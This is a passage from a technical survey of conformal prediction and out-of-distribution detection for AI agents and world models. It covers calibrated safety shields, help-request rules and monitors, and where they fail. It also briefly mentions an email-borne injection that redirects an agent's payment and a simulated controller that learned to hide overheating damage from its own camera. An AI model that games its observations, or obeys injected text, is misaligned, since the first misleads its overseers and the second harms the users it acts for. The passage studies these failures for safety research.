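If a company calibrates its world model on recordings of one control policy and then lets a planner choose the actions, the new cases are no longer exchangeable with the old ones, even if neither the model nor the environment has changed. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) studies a closely related problem, in which an algorithm uses a trained model to choose which inputs the model must then make predictions for. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) extends this to agents whose every choice can depend on all the data so far.

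Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured how much such a shift can reduce coverage. They used a published world model that predicts image features, and 192 recorded one-step transitions of a real robot arm picking, pushing and folding. They drew calibration cases mostly from small movements and test cases mostly from large ones, where the model's errors tended to be larger. In the most extreme test, prediction sets with a nominal coverage of 90% covered only 55.0% of outcomes.

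Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced, can correct for this. Let w(x) be how many times as common the situation and action x are under the new policy as in the calibration data. Each calibration case i then gets the weight:

p_i = w(x_i) / (Σ_j w(x_j) + w(x))

Here x is the new case, and the sum runs over the calibration cases. The new case's share, w(x) divided by the same total, is assigned to an infinite error. The radius is the smallest error for which the weights of all errors up to and including it sum to at least 1 − α. If all the weights are equal, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

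Suppose 90 of 99 calibration movements were small, with errors of up to 1 cm, and nine were large, with errors of 2 to 4 cm. The ordinary radius is at most 1 cm. If the new policy makes half of its movements large, this radius covers no more than about half of the outcomes. Large movements are now 5.5 times as common as before, and small ones 0.55 times as common, so the calibration movements are weighted by these ratios. When the new movement is large, the 90 small ones have 47% of the weight in total and each large one has 5.3%. Adding the weights in order from the smallest error to the largest, the total reaches 90% only at the ninth large movement, which has an error of 4 cm, so the radius is 4 cm.

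Mittal and Gupta estimated the weights by training a classifier to tell old cases from new ones, using only information available before the outcome. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of both and gives a case a probability h of being new, that case's weight is h/(1 − h). The table shows the results for four sizes of shift. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

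| Total variation between old and new cases | Ordinary coverage | Weighted coverage | Effective number of calibration cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 25% | 81.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 46% | 69.0% | 91.8% | 175 |
| 64% | 55.0% | 90.9% | 73 |

The effective number of cases is (Σw)²/Σw². It falls as a few cases take most of the weight, which makes the radius less stable.

If the weights are wrong, the method is calibrated for a different distribution from the one the agent will meet. Mittal and Gupta prove that coverage is still at least:

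1 − α − TV(Q, Q̂)

Here Q is the true distribution of new cases, Q̂ is the distribution that the estimated weights imply, and TV is the total variation between them. In the most extreme test, the total variation was 0.9%, so guaranteed coverage was 89.1%. Capping the weights at 5 raised the effective number of cases from 73 to 125, but also raised the total variation to 18.7%, and coverage fell to 83.8%.

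The correction assumes that the same situation and action lead to the same distribution of outcomes as before. Whether this holds depends on what x includes. Suppose a tenth of the calibration databases had a cascade rule, half of the new ones do, and x contains the command but not the table definitions. The same command then leads to a cascade five times as often, and no weights based on x can correct for it. The new policy must also take only actions that could have occurred in the calibration data. If those data contain no deletions, for example, the correction has no examples of deletions to weight more heavily.

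The experiment was also an easy test of the correction. Mittal and Gupta resampled recorded movements instead of running a new policy, and gave the classifier the one feature that defined the shift. With a real planner, the weights must account for both its actions and the new situations they lead to. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that the ratios used as weights are hard to calculate in many dimensions, which has limited the use of these methods in practice. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence of the danger of ignoring a shift (55.0%) than of how well one can correct for it (90.9%).

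*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) presents another method, for robots whose surroundings react to them. Each time the policy changes, the method enlarges the radius by the most the change could add to the error. The method needs no weights, but it needs a known limit on how strongly the surroundings respond to a policy change.

### Adjusting the radius after each miss

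An agent that sees the outcome of each action can also correct its radius as it goes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed α with a value that changes after every prediction:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if the prediction set at step t missed the outcome and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size, 0.005 in the paper's experiments. With a target of α = 0.1, each miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which tends to make the next set larger, and each hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits cancel one miss, so α_t holds steady when one prediction set in ten misses.

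The long-run guarantee needs no assumption about the data, not even exchangeability. After T predictions, the share of misses differs from α by at most:

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

The proof relies on α_t staying close to the range from 0 to 1. If α_t falls below 0, the prediction set includes every outcome, so there are no misses and α_t rises again. If it goes above 1, the set is empty, so every prediction misses and α_t falls. Since α_t equals its starting value plus γ times the accumulated difference between the target miss rate and the actual misses, that difference must stay small too.

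Gibbs and Candès applied the method to the volatility of share prices. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, coverage with a fixed α fell far below 90% during the 2008 financial crisis, while coverage with the adaptive method stayed close to 90%.

With the settings above, the limit is 181/T. After 1,000 predictions, the share of misses could still be as high as 28%, and it is guaranteed to be within one percentage point of the target only after 18,100 predictions. Even then, the guarantee allows about 1,800 misses. A method that predicted "anything may happen" nine times out of ten and gave an empty set the tenth time would also have 90% coverage in the long run.

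This guarantee offers little protection against an irreversible action, because the method widens the radius only after a miss. If the prediction for the account deletion misses, the invoices are gone before the radius widens. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter periods, but they are still averages over many predictions.

The update also depends on the agent noticing its misses. After the reply "DELETE 1240", the agent would record a hit and make its next prediction set slightly smaller.

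### Checking plans against unsafe states

In robotics, conformal bounds can show whether a plan would stay safe despite the model's errors. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, calibrate a radius for each future step, using 1,000 recorded trajectories. From a given starting state, the world model predicts where the policy will lead, and the radius turns each predicted state into a region. If no region contains an unsafe state, the starting state passes. (A later section explains how to cover all the steps of a trajectory at once.)

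They then test N new starting states and calculate a lower limit on the probability that the policy stays safe:

(share that pass − √(ln(2/δ) / (2N))) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ)

The square root allows for having tested only a sample of starting states, and δ is the accepted chance that the sample is unrepresentative. With N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, as in their experiments, the guarantee can't exceed 83%, even if every tested state passes. When the task was to balance a pole on a cart, their method gave high guarantees for at least 50 steps, while none of the five comparison methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20. But a high guarantee doesn't mean that a policy is useful, since two of the other methods did well on simulated drones only because the drones had learned to stay almost still.

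The formula assumes conditional coverage, meaning that the conformal guarantee holds for every fixed starting state. Split conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average, so all the misses could fall among the starting states that passed. One would then have to subtract α from the fraction that passed instead of multiplying that fraction by 1 − α. If half of the starting states pass and α is 10%, this lowers the limit from 45% to 40%, before the other corrections. The two calculations agree if all of them pass.

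*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) builds the error bound into planning. Its world model predicts a latent state from camera images. A second network estimates the shape of the likely error region for each state and action, and conformal prediction sets the size of that region. The planner then searches for actions that keep the whole region of possible states away from a forbidden area. A classifier identifies the forbidden area, using a threshold set only from images that break the safety rule, much like the threshold for spills.

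In simulation, two robot arms had to move a rope around an obstacle. The planner avoided the obstacle in all 35 trials, compared with 69 to 78% for versions that had the same safety rule but no allowance for the model's error. It reached the goal slightly less often, in 89% of trials instead of 92%. When a robot had to move a cube without lifting its gripper too high, the safety rate was 94%, compared with 25 to 31%.

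These results show that the safety margin helps, but they are weaker evidence for the guarantee. Even with no collisions in 35 trials, the true collision rate could be as high as about 8%. The theorem also assumes that errors during planning are exchangeable with the calibration errors. Nath and colleagues support this assumption by calibrating on varied, randomized runs and keeping the planner near familiar states, but they don't reweight the cases. Mittal and Gupta's experiment shows how much coverage can fall when the assumption fails. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, instead apply conformal calibration to a predicted probability that a car or robot will stay safe.

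### Outcomes described in text

A language model's forecast has no obvious radius, but conformal prediction requires only a score that is higher when the outcome fits the forecast less well. One option is to group sampled forecasts as semantic entropy does, then score each outcome as 1 minus the share of forecasts that predict it. With ten samples, an outcome that seven of them predict scores 0.3, and one that none of them predicts scores 1. If the calibrated value is 0.8, the prediction set contains every outcome that at least two of the ten predict.

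This score also shows when sampling isn't good enough. Suppose that in at least 10 of 99 calibration cases, none of the samples predicted what happened. The 90th smallest score is then 1, so the set includes every possible outcome. With fewer such cases, the set contains only outcomes the model predicted, and it can miss the account deletion.

Another option is to score only the harm that the forecast left out, such as the number of rows lost that it didn't list. If the 90th smallest score among 99 past commands is 3, the bound is that the next command will delete at most three rows beyond those in its forecast. An agent can act on this bound without listing every possible outcome. Computing the scores requires a full log of changes for each calibration command.

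If two of the 99 past commands set off cascades that deleted thousands of unlisted rows, the 90% bound is still three rows. The 99% bound is the largest unlisted loss among the 99 commands, so the agent would have to treat every command, even a harmless edit, as one that might delete thousands of rows. Calibrating deletions separately would apply that large bound only to deletions, but a 99% bound for deletions requires at least 99 past deletions with complete logs.

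## When should a planner stop and ask for help?

Conformal prediction can also set a rule for when an agent acts alone and when it asks a person. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced this for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. Suppose someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. Their method, KnowNo, has four steps:

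1. A language model lists four different next steps. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the list.
2. The model answers the list as a multiple-choice question. The probability it gives to each letter is its confidence in that option.
3. The program keeps every option whose probability reaches a calibrated threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose, and the person stops the robot if none of them is right.

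Comparing letters avoids a problem with comparing whole sentences, which is that longer sentences tend to have lower probabilities.

To calibrate the threshold, people mark the correct option in 400 example tasks, and each task's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave that option. The conformal procedure then computes the threshold from these scores. If the threshold is 0.15 and the model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.7 and the metal one 0.2, both are above the threshold, so the robot asks for help. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.05, only the plastic bowl is above it, so the robot uses that one without asking.

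If the correct option remains, either the robot carries it out or the person picks it, so the rate at which it remains is also a success rate. Ren and colleagues make the threshold slightly more cautious so that, with 99% probability over the choice of calibration tasks, the success rate on new tasks is at least the target.

For a task with several steps, the calibration uses the lowest probability that the model gave to the correct option at any step. If these probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, the task's score is 0.6. If 0.6 passes the threshold, the correct option remains at all three steps, so the guarantee covers the whole task. As long as the correct option remains at every step, the robot makes only correct moves. The calibration tasks also consist of correct moves, so the robot's own choices don't lead it into situations unlike those tasks.

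Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on real robots with PaLM-2L, a language model that newer ones have long superseded:

| Test | Target | Chose correct actions | Completed the task | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, several steps | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% of trials |
| Sorting food, never asking | none | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen tasks, one step | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
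| Kitchen tasks, never asking | none | 62% | 51% | 0% |

An uncalibrated rule with about the same success rate asked for help in every food-sorting trial and in 81% of the kitchen trials. KnowNo's guarantee still holds with a worse model, but the planner has to ask more often. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain letters, KnowNo reached its kitchen target but asked for help in 86% of cases.

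### The right action with the wrong outcome

In the kitchen, the robot chose a correct action in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%. KnowNo's guarantee doesn't cover this gap, because its prediction set contains acceptable actions rather than possible outcomes, and the guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out the chosen action.

This makes KnowNo good at catching ambiguity about what the person wants. For the earlier request to delete "the old customer accounts", the model might give 0.5 to accounts closed before 2020 and 0.4 to those with no orders since 2020. Both pass the threshold, so the agent asks. Once the user has chosen the first reading, that option might get 0.97. The agent then runs the command without asking again, and the cascade rule deletes the invoices. The 0.97 was a good estimate of what the user had asked for, but it didn't cover the command's side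 effects.

What a language model has learned about consequences can still affect its probabilities. It may give the metal bowl a low probability because its training data included warnings about metal in microwaves. But this only helps if the model has learned the consequences correctly. If it has learned that deletions don't cascade, its probabilities will make the deletion look safer than it is.

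A company could instead mark an option as correct only if a full log of changes showed no unexpected damage. Suppose 5% of its calibration tasks involve a harmful cascade, and the model gives almost no probability to the safer option in those tasks. A target of 85% allows 15% of tasks to fail, which can include all of these, so the threshold may hardly change. A target of 99% allows only 1% to fail, so the sets must include the safer option in at least four-fifths of these tasks. The threshold then drops almost to zero, and the agent asks for help with nearly everything.

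### Fewer questions, and better ones

In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) tried to reduce needless questions by giving the model worked examples. People supplied the acceptable options for 400 past tasks, and a language model explained why they were acceptable. For a new task, the planner retrieves the three most similar examples and reasons about the options before choosing. The table shows results for GPT-4 Turbo on 200 simulated household tasks, with a target of 85% for the calibrated methods.

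| | KnowNo | Introspective, calibrated | Introspective, uncalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 84.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Asked for help | 77.5% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| Asked when the request was clear | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| Wrong when it was certain | 35.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% |

KnowNo came within half a percentage point of its 85% success target, but it was wrong in over a third of the cases where it acted without asking. It asked so often that these errors made up about 8% of all tasks, within the 15% of failures that the target allows. The guarantee is an average over all tasks, whether or not the agent asks for help, so it doesn't limit the error rate when the agent acts without anyone checking.

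The worked examples reduced these errors but not the most dangerous ones. The calibrated introspective planner was certain about an unsafe action in 1.5% of tasks, compared with 1.0% for KnowNo, a difference of one task. The uncalibrated version did best on nearly every measure but has no guarantee. Liang and colleagues also warn that their method can't distinguish between types of uncertainty, which could make it unsafe in critical systems.

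The number of options grows quickly with the number of robots. Three robots with 10 possible actions each have 1,000 combinations. In *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024), the robots choose in turn, each taking into account the choices before it. Each robot has its own prediction set, so the planner can tell which robot is uncertain. It then tries a different order, and asks a person only if that doesn't help. The guarantee covers the whole team's plan, but again assumes that every action works as intended.

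For tasks without a short list of options, "Conformal Language Modeling" describes a method that samples free-form answers and uses calibration to decide when to stop sampling and which answers to keep, so that the set probably contains an acceptable one. A related method removes doubtful claims from a long answer until the rest meet a calibrated standard. Applied to forecasts, it could remove an invented side effect, but it couldn't add the missing invoices.

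### Agents that use apps and tools

Newer methods put a calibrated check between an agent's proposed action and its execution. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that operate a phone. One model estimates the risk of each proposed tap or text entry. If the estimated risk is below a threshold, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise, a second model decides whether the agent should ask for confirmation, reconsider or stop.

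Calibration sets the highest threshold for which (harmful calibration actions let through + 1) / (all calibration actions + 1) stays within a chosen budget. With 999 calibration actions and a 1% budget, the threshold can let through at most nine harmful ones. The budget is a share of all proposed actions, including those the check blocks, although Feng and colleagues describe it as a share of autonomous actions. If the agent carries out only a fifth of its proposals alone, a 1% budget means that up to 5% of those could be harmful.

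On 150 phone tasks designed to involve harm, CORA was much better at intervening in the right places than AutoGLM, the agent it was added to, with an F1 score of 0.85 compared with 0.40. Yet its harm rate was slightly higher, at 4.4% compared with 3.6%. On another benchmark, MobileRisk, CORA caught 76% of the unsafe cases but also flagged 54% of the safe ones.

The harm labels are a more basic limitation. The annotators could see only the user's goal, the current screen and the proposed action, and the rules barred them from using later outcomes. This prevents the risk model from learning from information it won't have when it runs, but it also limits the guarantee to harm that is visible in advance. If the screen shows "Delete 1,240 accounts?" and the user requested exactly that, an annotator would probably label the tap as safe.

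A single limit on the overall violation rate can also hide failures in the parts of an action that matter most. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies tool calls that an attacker has tampered with, for example by hiding text in an email so that the agent pays an invoice into the wrong account. Fields that specify a target, such as a recipient or account, made up about 12% of all fields in the data, so a 1% limit on violations overall could allow a rate of about 8% among those fields. In one test with a 10% limit, the overall rate was only 2.9%, but every attacked target field got through.

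The method calibrates a separate threshold for each type of field. With a 1% limit on violations for targets, the violation rate was between 0% and 0.3% across six language models, compared with up to 21.2% for methods with a single threshold. These figures are optimistic because the detector had access to the attacker's text. Passwords and other credentials had at most 22 calibration examples, too few to certify a 1% limit, so the method pools rare types.

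Here a violation means that untrusted text changed a field against the user's intent. The command that deletes the accounts has the right target, and no attacker influenced it, so it would pass.

### Stopping when the forecast looks dangerous

The shield in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* calibrates its threshold on predicted failure instead, to limit the share of spill-causing movements that the robot accepts. The experiments show the drawbacks of this calibration when the world model's observations leave out what determines the outcome.

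A robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. One world model used only a camera, which can't show whether the bottle is full until rice comes out. Another also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger. Before calibration, the camera-only model gave a spill probability below 0.2 for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. The model with touch did so once in 50 trials.

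The researchers calibrated both shields on 50 movements that caused spills, aiming to accept at most 12% of such movements. The threshold was 0.02 for the camera-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch. In 50 new trials with a full bottle, both shields allowed a spill 14% of the time, close to the target. With an empty bottle, where tilting is harmless, the shield with touch allowed the movement in 60% of trials and the camera-only shield in 18%. The camera-only shield therefore came close to its target mainly by blocking most movements, whether the bottle was full or empty.

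In another experiment, a robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. Its controller used a fixed threshold instead of a conformal one. With only an ordinary camera, the robot failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With an added infrared camera, it lifted the pan every time. A third version received only ordinary images when it ran, but it had been trained to predict infrared images too. It also lifted the pan every time, though at less consistent temperatures. It apparently learned from the extra training data that lifting the pan prevents overheating, even without temperature readings when it ran.

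A hidden quantity can distort what a controller learns. In one simulation, a vehicle overheats in a hot area, but the damage appears in its camera images only after it leaves. The controller trained on those images learned to stay in the hot area, which kept the damage out of the images while the vehicle continued to overheat. An agent that learns from database replies could develop a similar fault, because those replies leave out cascaded deletions.

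Conformal calibration could compensate for the opaque bottle because the spills were visible afterwards and the researchers could label them. For a world model that predicts deletions, the database definitions would serve the same purpose as the touch sensor. Without those definitions, a calibrated shield may have to block every deletion.

### Limiting how far a new policy departs from a safe one

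*Conformal Policy Control* uses observed violations, so it doesn't need a forecast of what an action will do. It starts with a safe policy whose risk is known to be acceptable and a new policy that performs better but may be riskier. The combined policy gives each action a probability proportional to:

min(π_new, β × π_safe)

Here π_new and π_safe are the probabilities that the two policies give to the action. A small β reproduces the safe policy, and a large one reproduces the new policy.

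Suppose the safe policy deletes records without checking the definitions in 10% of cases and checks first in 90%, while the new policy does the reverse. With β = 1, the formula gives both actions a weight of 0.1, so the combined policy deletes without checking half the time. If 4% of unchecked deletions do damage and checked ones never do, the risk is 0.4% under the safe policy, 2% under the combined policy and 3.6% under the new one. Calibration estimates such risks by reweighting the violations recorded under the safe policy. It raises β from a very low value and stops before the estimated risk, including an allowance for the unknown next case, exceeds the limit.

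For losses between 0 and 1, the theorem guarantees an expected loss of at most:

α + max(α, 1 − α) × ε

The last term, ε, measures the relative change in β if one calibration case were replaced. With a 2% limit and ε = 0.05, the guarantee is only 6.9%. The theorem also requires exact weights, which take too much computation, so the experiments use approximations.

In a test that imitates the design of biological molecules, more than 80% of the proposed sequences soon broke the rules when violations weren't controlled. The method limited violations, and moderate limits led to slightly better designs, probably because fewer trials were wasted. But those limits allowed violation rates above 60%, which may be acceptable for designs that can be discarded but not for deletions. The guarantee also holds only on average across situations, and it assumes that the kinds of situation don't change.

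### The list, the calibration tasks and the person

KnowNo's fifth option, "an option not listed here", covers cases where the correct action is missing from the model's suggestions. If that option remains in the set, the person can supply the missing action. This depends on the model giving the option enough probability when its own suggestions are wrong, and a model with no information about the cascade rule has little basis for doing so. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by listing every action a robot can take, which is possible for a fixed set of skills and objects but not for every command an agent could write.

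The calibration tasks must also resemble the ones the agent will face. Ren and colleagues needed about 1.5 hours to label 400 single-step tasks and 4 hours for tasks with several steps, so recalibrating for a new kitchen is feasible. Recalibrating is harder for a company whose agent gets new tools every week, especially if labeling requires running commands on a copy of a database.

Ren and colleagues assume that the person always answers correctly. The kitchen robot asked for help in 67% of trials, so if the person chose wrongly one time in ten, its 87% success rate in choosing actions could fall by up to 6.7 percentage points. People usually know which bowl they meant. An employee who confirms that the accounts closed before 2020 should be deleted also knows what they want, but may know no more about the cascade rule than the agent does. It would be more useful for the agent to list the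 other tables that refer to those accounts when it asks, but it would first have to read the definitions.

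## Can an agent tell that it is in an unfamiliar situation?

A calibrated threshold is reliable only for cases like those in its calibration data. An agent could avoid relying on the threshold in other cases if it could recognize out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in the training data. Detectors for such inputs compare each new input with the training data and need no examples of wrong forecasts, so an agent can use them before it acts. But they measure how unfamiliar an input is, while the agent needs to know whether its forecast is wrong.

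### Four ways to measure unfamiliarity

A neural network turns each input into features, a vector of numbers that it uses for its task. One kind of detector measures how far an input's features are from those of the training data. The usual measure is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe for classifiers:

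d(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

Here h(x) is the input's feature vector, μ_c is the mean feature vector of training class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. A world model has no classes, so it can use a single mean. The matrix Σ adjusts for how much each feature normally varies. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. An input 5 away from the mean in the first feature scores 25, while one 5 away in the second scores 0.25.

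Density detectors use a generative model trained to assign a probability density p(x) to every input, and the score is −log p(x). Reconstruction detectors use a network trained to compress inputs into a short vector and restore them. The score is the difference between the original and restored inputs, which tends to be larger for unfamiliar inputs.

Burda and colleagues published random network distillation in 2019 as a way to encourage exploration. It uses two networks. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to predict the first one's outputs on the training data. The prediction error is the score, and it tends to be larger for inputs unlike the training data. Chance in the environment does not directly raise the score, because the first network always gives the same output for the same input. But the score has no direct connection to what an action will do.

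### Limits of detection

Detectors based on a network's features can only use differences that the network has learned to represent. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on photos of airplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect photos of dogs. A random dog photo scored higher than a random photo from the familiar classes only 53.7% of the time (an AUROC of 0.537). Separating cats from airplanes and trucks doesn't require features that separate cats from dogs. A world model trained on databases without cascade rules might compute almost the same features for a new database whether or not it has them.

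Even when the features capture the difference between familiar and foreign inputs, the detector has no information about which features matter. Li and colleagues computed the distance using only the features that best separated a particular set of foreign images, which raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But features chosen for one set made detection worse on others. They also point out that ensemble disagreement becomes less useful as familiar data accumulate. With unlimited data, the models would agree everywhere, so their disagreement could no longer be used to detect foreign inputs.

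A density detector treats an input as familiar if a generative model gives it a high likelihood, but unfamiliar inputs can also get high likelihoods. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a generative model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of animals and vehicles, and tested it on pictures of house numbers. The house numbers averaged 2.389 bits per dimension and new CIFAR-10 photos averaged 3.464, where a lower value means a higher likelihood. A density detector would therefore have treated the house numbers as more familiar than the photos. Two other kinds of generative model had the same problem.

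An input can have a high density without resembling any training example. If an image consists of 3,072 numbers that each follow a standard bell curve, the all-zero image has the highest density, but samples lie about 55 units away from it. A more accurate model of the familiar data also doesn't necessarily detect foreign inputs better. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar inputs follow a bell curve around 0 and foreign ones a bell curve around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs has an AUROC of 0.86, because it assigns −2 and 2 the same density. A model that wrongly puts the familiar inputs far to the left reaches 0.92, because it assigns larger numbers lower densities.

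Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend a 2022 paper and prove that no method can learn this kind of detection in general. By their definition, a successful method sees only familiar data and approaches the best possible detector as those data grow, whatever the foreign inputs are. This is impossible if familiar and foreign inputs can overlap. Suppose a robot's training data contain pushes of 1 to 10 newtons. The best detector flags strong pushes if most pushes between 8 and 10 newtons will come from a foreign source, but it flags weak ones if the foreign pushes will be between 1 and 3 newtons. The training data are the same in both cases, so no method can learn from them which detector is best.

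Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable for detectors built from fully connected networks only if there are finitely many possible inputs. They also find conditions under which detection is possible, such as when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that different settings need different detectors. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) turns several of the negative results into positive ones by using a weaker definition of learnability, which allows the amount of data needed to vary from case to case. An agent would still need some way to tell whether it had enough data for its own case.

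### Errors where training data are thin

An agent with a world model can check whether the current state, the proposed action or the predicted outcome is unfamiliar. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show why checking only the predicted outcome is risky. In one of their examples, a world model was trained without any data of a simulated car entering a certain dangerous area. When the planner evaluated driving into that area, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. The predicted state looked ordinary, even though no real car could have reached it that way.

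In a related test, a safety filter that used the density of the state alone identified 56% of unsafe states. Using the density of the state and action together raised this to 87%, and using ensemble disagreement raised it to 95%.

Another approach checks whether the predicted state could follow from the current one. *MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) trains a network on real transitions to estimate how far a prediction would have to move to become a plausible next state. Its AUROC for detecting the half of predictions with larger errors was 0.80 in one navigation environment and 0.69 in another, compared with 0.65 and 0.63 for a detector that fitted a single bell curve. The method misses predictions that are plausible but wrong, such as the result of turning right when the agent turns left. Giving the network the action as well didn't improve detection.

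Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, argue that such errors are mainly a problem of data coverage. They use "hallucination" for predictions that look plausible but depart from what really happens. Their dataset, MMBench2, contains 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including robot control and arcade games. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks and identified three types of failure:

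- In perceptual hallucination, the model misrepresents the scene before it predicts anything. For example, it may represent a new maze with the walls of a maze from its training data.
- In action-marginalized hallucination, the prediction barely depends on the action.
- In scene-diverging hallucination, a rollout contains impossible events, such as a ball in the game Pong jumping back into play after a point.

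Hansen and Wang propose three signals that need neither labels nor extra training. The first measures how much the predicted latent state changes when it is decoded into an image and encoded again. The model generates each state by gradually removing noise, so the second signal measures how much its estimate of the final state changes during the later steps, and the third measures how much the result varies between random starting points. Hansen and Wang divide all three signals by the usual amount of motion in the scene, because fast scenes raise them even when the prediction is good.

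On about 9,000 held-out sequences from the 200 training tasks, each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with rollout quality, so higher signals went with worse predictions. The table gives AUROC for two types of failure. An action counts as ignored if swapping it for another raises the error by less than 10%. A scene counts as diverging if the rollout is no better than repeating the last real image.

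| Score | Action ignored | Scene diverges |
|---|---|---|
| Change after decoding and encoding again | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Instability while removing noise | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Variation between random starting points | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Distance to the nearest training examples | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Amount of motion in the scene | 0.803 | 0.927 |

The signals clearly did better than distance from the training data. For diverging scenes, though, the amount of motion did almost as well as the best signal and slightly better than one of the others. The correlation also pools many tasks, so part of it may reflect differences in difficulty between tasks.

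To test the coverage claim, Hansen and Wang continued training but sampled every task equally often, instead of favoring tasks with long recordings. All three signals fell and the predictions improved. They then collected 50 new recordings for each of ten unseen tasks, choosing actions for which the first signal was high. These recordings raised average task performance, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.276 to 0.325. Recordings by experts or people raised it to 0.362, while recordings of random actions lowered it to 0.228. These scores come from only three attempts per task.

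This is good evidence that sparse training data cause many errors, at least in a fairly small model and in simulation. But none of the tests changed what happens when the agent takes a familiar action in a familiar state. If that changes, the model can learn the wrong outcome even from training data that cover the situation well.

### The same scene with different physics

Cao and Bansal (2026) tested this in *When World Models Lie* using UNISafe, a method introduced by Seo and colleagues. UNISafe's novelty score is the disagreement within an ensemble of small added networks. Conformal prediction sets the score's threshold using only familiar recordings, so it guarantees a limit on false alarms in familiar situations but not on missed warnings in unfamiliar ones. UNISafe treats any state above the threshold as a failure, like a collision, and learns a fallback policy that steers away from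 both.

This had worked well in Seo and colleagues' own tests. In one, a simulated arm had to remove the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. Over 1,000 trials, it failed 41% of the time with no filter, 30% with a filter that had no novelty score, and 20% with UNISafe. But Seo and colleagues warn that an agent can still mispredict a familiar transition.

Cao and Bansal trained a world model on 1,500 recordings of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The zone was not visible in the model's observations. UNISafe's novelty score was no higher inside the zone than outside, and it stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle. The score stayed low because the networks in the ensemble agreed with one another, having all learned from recordings in which a car at that position and angle moved at normal speed.

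The gap between predicted and observed states rose as soon as the car entered the zone. Cao and Bansal measure this gap as:

e_t = ‖z_t − ẑ_t‖

Here ẑ_t is the latent state that the world model predicted for step t, and z_t is the one it computes after receiving the new camera image. The safety filter converts recent gaps between the two into a radius, using the adaptive conformal update described earlier. It then evaluates the next action by the most dangerous state within that radius of the prediction. In the slippery zone, the radius grew and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle.

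Results with robot arms were more mixed. In simulation, an arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under normal conditions, Cao and Bansal's method had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the other methods. Cao and Bansal then changed the length of the model's time step or gave it delayed images. Under these conditions, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often left the task unfinished because it kept classifying states as unfamiliar and triggering the fallback policy until the robot stalled. Cao and Bansal's method failed more often than UNISafe but had the highest success rate.

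On a real arm, Cao and Bansal replayed recordings of a robot throwing a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the robot jerked the dustpan, UNISafe prevented many of the failures, because the movement was unlike those in its training data. When the camera images were ten steps old, about two-thirds of a second, UNISafe's novelty score stayed below the threshold, because the images still looked familiar even though they no longer matched the robot's position. Cao and Bansal's method still prevented many failures with the old images, and the best of the other methods prevented only half as many. Each condition had only 20 failed recordings, and the replayed actions couldn't adapt to what the filter did.

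### Unfamiliar or wrong

Familiarity and correctness can occur in any combination. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 forecasts, 100 of them in unfamiliar situations:

| | Forecast is right | Forecast is wrong |
|---|---|---|
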